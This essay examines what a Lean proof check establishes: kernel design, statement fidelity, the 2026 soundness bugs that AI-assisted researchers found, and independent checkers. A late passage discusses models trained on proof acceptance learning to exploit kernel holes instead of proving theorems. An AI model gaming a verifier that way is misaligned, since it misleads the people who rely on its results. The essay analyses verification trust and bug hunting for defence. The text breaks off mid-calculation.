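# What a machine-checked proof establishes: kernel correctness, statement fidelity and the gap between a proof and a theorem

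## How a computer checks a proof, and what remains to be asked

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, so that a machine can check every step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and HOL Light. Engineers use proof assistants to show that chips and programs meet their specifications, and mathematicians use them to confirm arguments too long or intricate for a referee to follow with confidence. Lean is the proof assistant most widely adopted by mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and its first version came out in June 2014.

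Mathematicians needed such a check before computers existed. Nobody can verify every result they build on, so most mathematicians rely on the word of referees and colleagues. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Proof assistants replace part of that reliance with a mechanical test. The test matters more now that AI systems write formal proofs so long that no one reads them, up to the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026. Confidence in a proof like that depends almost entirely on what the program's acceptance establishes.

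### The parts of a proof assistant

An ordinary proof is prose written for an expert, who fills in the gaps. A formal proof is a derivation without gaps, a sequence or tree of rule applications that leads from axioms to a formal statement. Each rule is simple enough for a program to test whether it has been applied properly, so checking a formal proof is routine even when finding it takes great ingenuity or computing power. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. But as Barendregt and Wiedijk point out in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, a procedure can decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, and proof assistants exist because of that difference.

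Lean's formal language is a dependent type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type `Nat`, for natural number. Statements are also types. The statement "0 + n = n" is a type whose members, if it has any, are its proofs. Proving the statement means building an expression of that type, called a proof term, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type.

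Definitions name expressions, and theorems name statements that come with proof terms. Axioms are statements the system accepts without proof. Lean users normally allow three: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. People have to build everything else in mathematics, from the real numbers to measure theory, by writing definitions and theorems. Most of those written for Lean are in Mathlib, a community library of more than a million lines.

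The statistician Pietro Coretto describes using such a library in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026). In a statistics paper, an author will write "by dominated convergence", citing a standard theorem on when a limit may pass inside an integral, without further detail. In Lean, the author must supply four things: a proof that each function in the sequence is measurable, a dominating function with a proof that it is integrable, a proof that it dominates the sequence, and a proof that the sequence converges. If one is missing, the compiler points to it. Coretto adds that a library does not need to be trusted separately, because every theorem in it has passed the same check. This is true of the theorems, but a definition passes the check if it is well formed, even if it is the wrong definition.

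Few people could write proof terms by hand, so authors write in a compact notation and use tactics, which are commands such as "do induction" or "rewrite with this identity". The elaborator, a large and extensible program, turns all this into full expressions of the type theory. A separate program, the kernel, then checks the result. The kernel does no searching and takes no hints, and Lean's developers deliberately keep it small. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it should not be able to produce a false theorem, because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic builds.

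### One theorem from keyboard to verdict

A small example from Lean's own tutorial shows the whole path. Lean defines the natural numbers with two constructors: `zero` is a number, and if `n` is a number then so is `succ n`, its successor. Addition works by recursion on the second argument:

- m + zero = m
- m + succ n = succ (m + n)

With these definitions "n + 0 = n" needs no argument, since it is the first line. "0 + n = n" is another matter. The second argument is now the unknown `n`, neither of the two lines applies to it, and so the left side does not simplify. The proof needs induction. In Lean one can type:

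```lean
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

The text before `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. `rfl` stands for reflexivity, the principle that a thing equals itself. `ih` refers to the induction hypothesis, here `0 + k = k`, and `congrArg Nat.succ ih` applies the successor function to both sides.

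The elaborator starts with the statement. The character `0` could stand for a natural number, a real number or a matrix of zeros, and `+` has as many meanings as there are things to add. Because the author declared `n` to be a `Nat`, the elaborator picks the natural-number versions and writes them out in full. Then it runs the tactics and assembles a proof term. With some detail left out, the term comes to this:

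```lean
fun n => Nat.rec (motive := fun x => 0 + x = x)
  rfl
  (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
  n
```

`Nat.rec` is the induction principle that Lean generates from the definition of `Nat`. Its first argument, `motive`, is the property being proved. The remaining arguments are the base case, the induction step and the number `n` to which the conclusion applies.

The kernel then works out the type of this term. For the base case it needs a proof of "0 + 0 = 0". It unfolds the definition of addition, finds that the left side is 0, and accepts `rfl`. In the induction step, the term supplies a proof of "succ (0 + k) = succ k", but the induction principle requires "0 + succ k = succ k". The second line of the definition of addition turns one into the other, so the kernel accepts the proof. The whole term therefore has the type "for every n, 0 + n = n". Finally, the kernel compares this type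 with the statement the author declared. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checker, calls this comparison "where the rubber meets the road". The two match, so Lean adds `zero_add` to its theorems. If the author had given `rfl` as the entire proof, the comparison would have failed and Lean would have reported an error.

Authors seldom write a long proof from top to bottom, so Lean has a placeholder for parts they have yet to supply:

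```lean
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := sorry
```

Lean compiles this line but warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. The elaborator has filled the hole with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which yields a proof of any statement. The kernel is correct to accept the result, because the theorem does follow from that axiom. Lean will also accept "0 = 1" if it is proved this way, with the same warning.

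The warning appears only at the theorem that contains the `sorry`, not at later theorems that use that theorem. The usual editor marks a finished theorem with two blue check marks, which, according to Lean's manual, appear even when a result it depends on is incomplete. To find such gaps, a user can run `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. It lists no axioms for the full proof of `zero_add` and `sorryAx` for the placeholder version. Coretto writes that "What the kernel certifies is a conditional", meaning that if the axioms and the stated hypotheses hold, so does the conclusion.

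### Why the checker is small

A proof checker is a computer program and can have bugs, so readers can reasonably ask why they should believe it. Two answers go back to the first proof assistants.

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived Automath in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, count it as the first such system that worked, and its ideas contributed to the calculus of constructions, the family of type theories to which Lean's logic belongs. Its users had to supply every detail themselves, yet they formalized an entire textbook on the construction of the real numbers. De Bruijn answered the worry about bugs by arguing that a proof may fill megabytes while the program that checks it stays short, because the program only confirms that each step obeys one of a few rules. A logician can read a program of that size,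 and anyone who distrusts it can write another and use it to check the same proof. Barendregt and Wiedijk turned this into a standard, the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if a small independent program can check its proofs.

The second answer came from a shortage of memory. In 1972 Robin Milner built a proof checker at Stanford called LCF, for Logic for Computable Functions, which stored each proof as a data structure. The laboratory's computer could address little more than a megabyte, and dozens of researchers shared it. After moving to Edinburgh around 1973, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs, as Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL*.

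Milner made it safe to keep a theorem without its proof by making theorems a special type of data in his new system. Only functions that implement the rules of the logic can produce a value of this type. One of them, for example, takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write tactics as elaborate as they like, but a tactic can create a theorem only by calling these functions. Milner and his colleagues designed a new programming language, ML, whose type system enforces this restriction.

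Isabelle and HOL Light descend from LCF, while Rocq and Lean follow de Bruijn in storing proof terms. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares the drawbacks of the two designs. An LCF system keeps no certificate, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. If the proofs are stored, the sceptic has to trust only the logic and their own checker, but the files are very large. Paulson, who built Isabelle, finds advocates of stored proofs a little smug about this. He also wants proof scripts that people can read, which neither design provides. Both kinds of kernel ignore the script, but a reader who follows it may notice an unexpected step in the argument and trace it to a bad definition.

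### Pollack's two questions

In 1997, the computer scientist Robert Pollack imagined somebody handing over computer files and announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and asked how the files could help someone decide whether to believe the theorem. Such files now exist for a Lean proof that Anthropic has announced. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a Trail of Bits post about a Lean bug that let a bogus proof of the same theorem pass as checked.

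Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a derivation in the formal system they are supposed to use. This is a formal question, so a machine can answer it. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end of the derivation expresses the intended theorem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Somebody has to read the formula to answer this, because no machine can compare it with an idea in people's heads.

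On the first question, Pollack follows de Bruijn in asking the reader to understand a simple checker instead of a vast proof. In the mailing-list post *computer proofs*, Pollack (1998) claims only that the checker is much simpler than many informal textbook proofs, not that it provides certainty. The argument depends on the checker being smaller than the proof. Pollack repeats J Moore's remark about the prover NQTHM that, for years, a sceptic would have done better to read every proof anyone had checked with it than to read the program, because the program was longer.

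Once the first question is answered, a reader can answer the second without reading the lemmas, because the checker has verified them. The reader still has to read the statement, any outstanding assumptions, and the definitions the statement uses, along with the definitions those depend on. For `zero_add`, these are the definitions of `Nat`, addition and equality. A reader who skipped them could miss a wrong definition. If someone had defined m + n as n, for example, the kernel would accept `rfl` as a proof of "0 + n = n", but the theorem would have nothing to do with addition.

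Pollack was answering a well-known 1979 attack by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that proofs earn belief through a social process, as mathematicians read, retell and use them, and that a machine-checked proof can only be taken on faith or not at all. Pollack accepts the first claim but replies to the second that independent checking is itself a social process. Different people can run the files through different checkers on different machines, and confidence can build gradually, as it does for an ordinary theorem. I think his reply succeeds on the first question. He also acknowledges, as a limit of his method, that belief in a machine's answer rests partly on physics, because the hardware has to behave as its designers predict, and nobody can confirm that by reading a program.

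### From an accepted file to a known theorem

Pollack's division is the right place to start, but each of his questions contains more than one. He writes that he is concerned with "derivability, not about truth", and he assumes a reader who already believes the logic to be consistent. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true has to examine that assumption too. He also observes that people read a string of characters while the checker works on a tree of symbols, so it takes one step to get from the tree to the string and another to get from the string to its meaning. With these steps written out, the route from a passed check to a piece of mathematical knowledge has six premises:

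1. The program accepted the file. This fails if somebody overlooked a warning, or ran the check on a different file from the one they published.
2. A derivation of the checked statement therefore exists. A bug in the kernel, or in the software and hardware around it, could let through a step that the rules forbid.
3. The axioms are good enough for the conclusion of that derivation to be true. They would not be if they contradicted one another, or if an author had added a false one.
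4. The statement that the kernel checked is the one on display. Redefined notation, or a character that only looks like the familiar one, would break the link.
5. The displayed statement means what its author intended. A definition that differs from the usual one is enough to spoil this, and so is a missing hypothesis or a set of conditions that nothing satisfies.
6. The result is therefore a known theorem. This would not follow if knowing a theorem took more than good evidence of its truth, for instance a person who understands why it holds.

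The first three premises together establish a truth, but only the fourth and fifth connect it to the claim people care about. If the second or third premise fails, there may be no theorem at all, whereas a failure of the fourth or fifth usually leaves a valid theorem that differs from the intended one. The second kind of failure is harder to notice because every program involved has worked correctly.

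Extra effort on one premise does little to support the others. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, gives more reason to believe the second premise but none to believe the fifth. Careful reading of the statement supports the fifth premise but not the second, and is at least manageable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so a person or an AI agent can compare them with the intended claim.

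Lean's manual ends its advice on validating proofs with the assumptions that remain even under the strictest procedure it recommends, including the soundness of the logic, its correct implementation in the kernel, and the absence of human error in the trusted statement. The sixth premise is not on that list, and no software could supply it. A proof can certify that a conclusion follows without making clear why. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) traces this distinction to the dispute over the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. Passing every check does not settle whether a theorem with a certificate but no explanation counts as known.

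## Kernel correctness: when acceptance means that a derivation exists

A kernel is correct if it accepts only what is derivable in the logic it implements. A correct kernel may still reject a valid proof because it runs out of memory or fails to detect that two expressions are equal. This wastes some of the user's time but doesn't lead anyone to believe a false theorem, whereas accepting a step that the rules forbid could.

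Kernel correctness is distinct from consistency, which is a property of the logic rather than the program. Either can fail without the other. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard showed that it derives a contradiction. A correct kernel for that theory would accept a proof of the contradiction. In 2026 several people found places where Lean's code did not follow the rules of its type theory, though nobody derived a contradiction from the rules themselves. Repairing the code does not establish that the rules are consistent, and *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a Lean certificate still depends on the type theory being at least consistent.

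### Why one bad proof is enough

In Lean, `False` is a statement with no proofs. Technically it is an inductive type, like `Nat`, but with no constructors. Lean generates an induction principle for it as it does for `Nat`, and since there are no cases to cover, the principle turns a proof of `False` into a proof of anything at all:

```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

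Here `P` is an arbitrary statement and `h` is a supposed proof of `False`. The theorem is legitimate, and logicians call its principle *ex falso quodlibet*, "from a falsehood, whatever you like". It is harmless as long as nobody can supply `h`. If a bug lets the system accept even one proof of `False`, any statement can be proved in one more line, including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

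*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large algebra collaboration that used Lean, defines a soundness bug as a kernel bug that allows someone to prove false statements. A proof of any false theorem can usually be turned into a proof of `False` easily. For example, if the kernel accepts a proof of "0 = 1", combining it with the ordinary proof that 0 and 1 differ gives `False`. People looking for soundness bugs therefore try to prove `False` directly, and a bug report usually consists of a short proof of it. But if the proof of `False` depends on contradictory hypotheses, the kernel has worked correctly and the mistake was made by whoever wrote the hypotheses.

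A soundness bug can therefore affect any theorem. A missing check in a rarely used feature is enough to prove a theorem in number theory that has nothing to do with that feature. Most of the argument about how much a soundness bug matters is about how hard it is to trigger, which varies from bug to bug.

### The record of 2026

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in less than two months, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Lean 4.32.2 (2026), Lean 4.33.0 (2026) and Lean 4.34.0 (2026).

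| Release | Fault | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | The kernel did not check certain hidden definitions for stray variables | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel left some arguments in nested inductive types unchecked (issue #14576) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Three further bugs: one in the module system, one in the handling of type levels, one from a clash with the kernel's internal names | The notes name no finder |
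| 4.34.0, 14 September | The kernel's record of past comparisons made its answers depend on their order | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | The kernel skipped a check on projections, which extract a field from a structure | Selsam, with internal models |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | A counter in the software beneath the kernel could overflow | Selsam, with internal models |

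Which users were exposed depended on the bug. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. Tactics are metaprograms, and most are harmless. But a metaprogram can also hand a declaration straight to the kernel, bypassing the elaborator's checks. Hulin's bug required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. People who receive proofs from strangers should therefore use a tool called comparator, which has the kernel recheck an exported copy of the proof away from the code that produced it. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but Kumar's bug and the bug in type levels did, because a bad proof that exploited either one could survive the export.

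Kumar's bug became the best known because it came with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, unsolved for nearly a century, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar published his Lean proof on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. De Moura described the incident in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), where he called the fault "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

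The bug was in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type itself inside another container, as when a tree is defined as a node with a list of trees. The kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type, here a special-purpose "list of trees", and checking that in place of the original. This works for lists because the auxiliary type's constructors mention trees, and the kernel checks them there. But some containers have a parameter that none of their constructor fields mention, called a phantom parameter. The auxiliary type for such a container omitted whatever the author had put in the phantom position, so the kernel never checked it. An author could put an ill-typed expression there and use it to build a proof of `False`. The elaborator does check that position, so only a metaprogram that bypassed the elaborator could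 trigger the bug.

Kumar's file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. According to de Moura's postmortem, nanoda did check the phantom position but had an unrelated bug in its handling of projections, which Jeremy Chen had already reported. In the one spot that Lean's kernel never inspected, the file placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The proof therefore had to exploit two separate bugs, where a single shared flaw would have been enough to fool both checkers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026), two of the three critics to whom Pollack was replying in 1997, emphasize this double failure in *The Industrialization of Noise* and attribute it to blind spots that the two checkers shared, which de Moura's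 account contradicts.

People have searched other proof assistants for kernel bugs too. Tristan Stérin found seven in Rocq's kernel with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He cautions that the Rocq search had better tips from experts, so the number is a poor basis for ranking Rocq against other systems. Bug counts are also a poor basis for comparing years. Lean's count rose in the summer of 2026 because people had begun to search with much better tools, not because its kernel had deteriorated. The fault in the kernel's record of comparisons, for example, was already there in version 4.28.0.

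### How a sound test led to a contradiction

Selsam's first bug deserves a closer look, because each part of the code involved was reasonable taken alone.

To check a proof term, the kernel must repeatedly decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. In the proof of `zero_add`, it had to unfold addition to establish that `0 + succ k` and `succ (0 + k)` are equal. No program can settle every such question in Lean's type theory, so the kernel uses a test that is sound but incomplete. If the test returns "equal", the expressions are equal according to the rules, but it can also return "not equal" for expressions that are equal.

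The results of an incomplete equality test need not be transitive, even though equality is. The test can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C, because it compares A and C directly without using B as an intermediate step.

To avoid repeating work, Lean's kernel cached successful comparisons by grouping expressions it had found equal. After it found A equal to B and B equal to C, all three were in one group, so it treated A and C as equal. But if it compared A and C first, it returned "not equal", so the result depended on the order of the comparisons.

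Both results are allowed, since "equal" is correct and an incomplete test may fail to recognize that two terms are equal. The harm came from getting both answers to what should have been the same question. When someone declares an inductive type, the kernel generates its recursor, an induction principle such as `Nat.rec`. It computes the recursor's type, which lists the arguments a user must supply, separately from the computation rule, which determines what the recursor does with them. In a declaration written to exploit this, both steps depended on the same comparison but got different answers. The type then required an induction step that takes an induction hypothesis, while the rule applied that step without one.

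Lean's developers keep public test files for anyone who writes a checker, and *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows what happens next. The following argument takes the place of the missing hypothesis, which leads to a statement with two distinguishable proofs. Lean's logic treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so two different things become equal, and `False` follows.

A simple repair makes the kernel record each comparison under its own pair of expressions, so earlier comparisons don't affect later ones. The developers also made the kernel check the recursors it generates, including whether each computation rule yields a result of the right type. They describe this as defence in depth, and it could catch a similar mismatch with an unforeseen cause.

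De Bruijn answered doubts about the checker by saying that a person can read it. This bug shows how much that person has to check. A reader would have found the equality test sound and recognised the cache as a standard data structure for grouping equal things. To find the mistake, the reader had to ask whether the test's results are transitive, and then whether any other part of the kernel relies on getting the same result twice.

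### The dispute over kernel size

The obvious remedy is to give readers less to read. Paulson argued for this in a July 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He opened with "Sensational news!" about the Collatz conjecture, then explained that the proof was wrong. He said he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but he thought there were lessons to learn.

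He complains that Lean and Rocq build into their kernels much that other systems do without. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines in a single file and has no built-in inductive types. When a user declares a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs it from existing functions and sets, then proves from the basic rules that it has the expected induction principle. If that program has a bug, the proof fails and the user gets an error message. In Lean, the kernel itself generates the induction principle, so a bug there can produce a false theorem.

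The 2026 record gives some support to Paulson's view. At least three of Lean's eight bugs arose in the kernel's handling of inductive types: the unchecked phantom arguments, the internal name clash, and the order-dependent cache, which became dangerous through a recursor. In HOL Light, the corresponding code would have been outside the kernel.

The extra code in the Lean and Rocq kernels serves practical purposes. These kernels can run recursive functions while checking a proof, so a proof can leave a calculation to the kernel, whereas a HOL Light proof has to justify every step by a rule. Lean and Rocq users also want to write programs and proofs in one language and to store the proofs as objects that another checker can read. Constructing everything from simpler parts is possible, but it is laborious and can make those proof objects very large. These benefits have to be weighed against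 how often the extra code introduces bugs.

Bug counts do not settle which design is more prone to bugs, because a system with many users and many unusual features will collect more reports than a plain one that few people try to break. Stérin's caveat about expert tips is another example of this problem. Paulson has published a survey comparing the soundness bugs reported in different provers. In RebelPotato's Hacker News thread about the survey, one commenter was reluctant to call either design inherently more prone to bugs, but admitted to being slightly warier of large or inaccessible kernels. A better reason than bug counts to prefer small kernels is that code outside the kernel cannot produce a false theorem by itself, however bad it is.

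A small kernel may still contain mistakes. In an Isabelle mailing-list thread with Matthias Schmalz, a contributor who signed himself Mark listed ways an LCF-style system could go wrong, starting with the kernel. He wrote that most HOL systems, perhaps all, had at some stage got a delicate operation such as substitution wrong. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, wrote in 2016 that no LCF-style prover had been completely correct in decades. According to Ken Kubota, who disputed some of this on the same mailing list, Wenzel granted that HOL Light's kernel is provably safe but objected that it runs in OCaml, an unsafe programming environment. If Wenzel is right, shrinking the kernel further would not help, because the remaining risk is in the environment that runs it.

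### Faults below the kernel

A kernel is a program that relies on a compiler, a runtime (the supporting code that manages memory while a program runs), libraries, an operating system and a processor. A fault in any of these can make a correctly written kernel accept something it should reject.

The third of Selsam's bugs was of this type. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count falls to zero. The counter has 32 bits, and a hostile input could make it wrap around, so that the runtime freed an object the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, Selsam's method turned this into a proof of `False`. Correct rules in the kernel's source code would not have prevented this, because the expressions changed while the kernel was reading them. Lean's developers fixed the fault by freezing any counter that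 reaches its limit. Kernels that do not run on the Lean runtime never had the problem.

Gopinathan had earlier found a bug in the same layer. In April 2026, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, he described testing a verified Lean implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library, with machine-generated inputs. He found a buffer overflow, where a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, which the proofs about zlib did not cover. The string bug behind the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also outside the kernel. Trail of Bits explain that Lean's logical definition of a string function and its compiled version gave different results, which matters only when compiled code stands in for part of a proof.

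Lean's kernel also relies on GMP, a library for exact arithmetic, to handle large numbers, because representing one million as a million nested successors would be too slow. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, and Lean has required the newer version since release 4.34.0. Compiler bugs can cause similar errors. A bug in the widely used compiler gcc once made MiniSat, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, report that a satisfiable formula had no solution.

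The processor is the lowest layer a kernel depends on. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, describes the 1994 Pentium chip, which made small errors in some divisions and led Intel to recall it. He thinks the error was probably insignificant in practice. Kernels do not use floating-point division to check proofs, but the case shows that chips can also have design faults, which every copy of the chip repeats.

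DeMillo and Lipton draw a general objection from this. They cite Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, who showed in 1984 that reading a program's source code cannot establish that the program is safe, because the compiler that translates it may be corrupt. They argue that verification hides the chain of trust without ending it, because a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must still trust the kernel, the C++ compiler that built it, the operating system and the language model that wrote the proof.

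They are right that the chain does not end, and that the promise they quote from Lean's home page, that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", is too strong. But the language model does not belong on their list. If the kernel and everything beneath it work, the validity of a proof term does not depend on who wrote it, provided that the author's code cannot interfere with the check. The other items are not equally worrying. A random hardware error is far more likely to crash the program or make it reject a valid proof than to make it accept an invalid one, and running the check again on another machine will usually expose the error. A repeatable flaw like the wrapping counter is more serious because an attacker can exploit it, just as they could exploit a bug in the kernel itself.

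### Honest proofs and hostile ones

Many users of proof assistants would reply that no honest proof has ever failed because of a kernel bug. In the thread with Schmalz, Paulson said he knew of no work that a prover's soundness bug had ruined, but he had seen plenty spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms, or proofs of properties that did not matter.

A good explanation for this record is that soundness bugs survive in code that ordinary work does not exercise, since users would soon notice a bug in code they ran often. An honest author's Lean code also passes through the elaborator, which would have rejected the ill-typed argument in the Collatz file before it reached the kernel. According to Lean's developers, all three bugs in release 4.34.0 need a deliberately constructed input and do not matter to a project that only processes its own source code. To be misled by such a bug, an honest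 author would have to write by accident a declaration that took a skilled attacker some effort to design, and then fail to notice that it makes every statement provable.

Even honest users can wrongly believe that a proof has been checked. Isabelle checks many parts of a file in parallel and continues past a stuck proof on the assumption that it will eventually succeed. Paulson recounts that a student once handed in work containing such a proof, and that the work was "almost entirely incorrect and he had no idea". The student had mistaken what he saw on his screen for a completed check, but the kernel had certified nothing false. Running Isabelle from the command line would have reported the failure.

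So the argument holds up well for libraries that people write in good faith, but it depends on who is writing. Andrej Bauer made this point on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), years before it became pressing. He wrote that mathematics is a cooperative activity in which people deal with mistakes easily, and that an adversarial setting has different requirements. His example was proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run and the recipient's computer checks the proof first. The sender may have a strong reason to look for a flaw in the checker.

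AI brings some of that setting into mathematics, even where nobody means to cheat. Developers train models to write proofs by rewarding them when the proof assistant accepts. This rewards finding holes in the kernel as well as finding valid proofs, and a long enough automated search will try things that no human author would. One of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), who gives his name as Max, bets money on this reasoning. He argues that this sort of training reliably produces models that cheat, and that it would be silly to suppose Lean is exempt. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs on purpose. The release notes attribute the three in 4.34.0 to deliberate adversarial testing, so they are evidence that models can break the kernel when asked to, but it remains an open question whether a model has done so unasked.

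DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict what they call a "Single Point of Collapse", in which an undetected defect lets a false lemma into a shared library, later proofs build on it, and the damage spreads without limit. Their logic is correct, since a false lemma can be used to prove `False`, and therefore anything. But they underrate how easy it is to recover. Once the bug is fixed, anyone can run the existing files through the repaired kernel, and any proof that needed the bug will fail, along with whatever depends on it. The danger comes from bugs that nobody has found yet, so it is good that people found eight in one summer.

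The absence of known harm from kernel bugs is also weaker evidence about machine-written proofs than about human ones, because people used to be protected partly by readers noticing surprising results. The Collatz "disproof" raised suspicion at once because it appeared out of nowhere and claimed to refute a conjecture that most mathematicians believe. The same bug would have allowed a proof of the conjecture just as readily. A bogus proof of something that everyone expects to be true, buried in millions of lines that nobody reads, would not have raised that suspicion.

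## What independent and verified checkers add

A second, independently written checker may reject a bad proof that depends on a kernel bug nobody has found yet. Lean 3 had several such checkers, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel over its entire release history. Lean 4 was almost a complete rewrite. Its kernel gained features for speed, some soundness bugs came in with them, and the old checkers no longer worked. In *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro calls this "a cautionary tale". He argues that tests alone will not prevent a repetition, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that an error was possible. He recommends writing the kernel again independently and proving it correct.

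### Degrees of independence

Two checkers are independent if a wrong acceptance by one does not make a wrong acceptance by the other more likely. No two Lean checkers fully meet this definition, since they all implement the same logic and read the same exported file. How close a pair comes depends on how much the two differ in their authors, programming languages, algorithms, and interpretations of the rules.

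The programming language is the easiest of these to vary. Nanoda, Chris Bailey's checker, is written in Rust and does not use Lean's runtime, so the overflowing reference counter could not affect it. Similarly, a kernel that does not use GMP will catch a proof that depends on a GMP bug. But a new language protects only against faults in the software below the kernel, because a programmer can translate a logical mistake from C++ into Rust without noticing it.

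A checker that uses a different algorithm from the official kernel protects against mistakes in the kernel's method. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), the notes for the patch that first carried the fixes for Selsam's three bugs, records that an OpenAI agent built two exploits on the order-dependent cache and that nanoda caught both. Carneiro's own checker, lean4lean, is a weaker second check because it follows the official C++ kernel closely, takes its data structure for expressions from Lean itself and, as Carneiro described it, kept the same kind of cache. He stayed close to the C++ kernel so that a proof that lean4lean is correct would also be good evidence about the official kernel, since most of the peculiarities he found in lean4lean were in both.

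Some checkers share code as well as an algorithm. The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a copy of nanoda with one shortcut added, so it will have inherited most of nanoda's bugs. By contrast, the Arena's page *Checker "kiota"* describes kiota as written from scratch. Kiota also derives the computation rules of recursors itself, while other checkers may read them from the exported file.

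AI has made it harder to tell whether two checkers have separate authors. The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel that Claude Code wrote entirely, in a new language called Vow. Claude also wrote con-leche, one of the verified checkers described below. Two kernels from the same model may contain the same misreading of a rule even if neither copies a line from the other. According to its description, the Vow kernel is "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the scores on the same page show that it accepts two invalid proofs.

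### The Lean Kernel Arena

Those scores come from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs every checker on the same files. In February the site had five checkers, three of them complete, according to Breitner (2026), a developer at the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean. By late November it had 36, written in languages including COBOL, Fortran and TeX.

The round in progress at that time had 97 invalid proofs, which a checker should reject, and 150 valid ones, which it should accept. Another 30 files test corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a file that uses a feature it does not support, and a crash or timeout also counts as declining. The ranking sorts checkers first by the number of invalid proofs they accept, then by valid proofs rejected, speed on Mathlib and files declined. The COBOL checker therefore ranks above a Java checker that accepts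 one invalid proof, even though the COBOL checker wrongly rejects 21 valid ones.

| Kernel | Language | 97 invalid proofs | 150 valid proofs | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 rejected | 150 accepted | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 rejected | 148 accepted, 2 declined | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 rejected | 143 accepted, 7 wrongly rejected | 40.3 min |
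| con-leche | Lean | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined | 9.6 min |

The times are processor times calculated from instruction counts. None of these five kernels accepted an invalid proof, but this shows only that they resist the tricks collected so far. Some of the invalid files are exploits that people kept after fixing the bugs. For example, the file with the missing induction hypothesis tests for a bug the official kernel had until August.

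The weaker checkers provide better evidence about independence. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and together they make 29 wrong acceptances. If these were spread at random, each file would average about 0.3. Instead, 16 of the 29 fall on five files, all of which concern nested inductive types. Six checkers, written in five different languages, accept the same one of these files. Two pairs among the six appear to be related, each pair being variants of one program, but that still leaves four projects with the same fault. Nested types are hard to implement, and people who never copied from each other make the same mistakes with them.

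### What shared faults do to the odds

Suppose that each of two checkers would wrongly accept a crafted file one time in a thousand. If they are independent, both accept it with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose they share a tenth of their faults, so that a file exploiting a shared fault gets past both. The probability becomes

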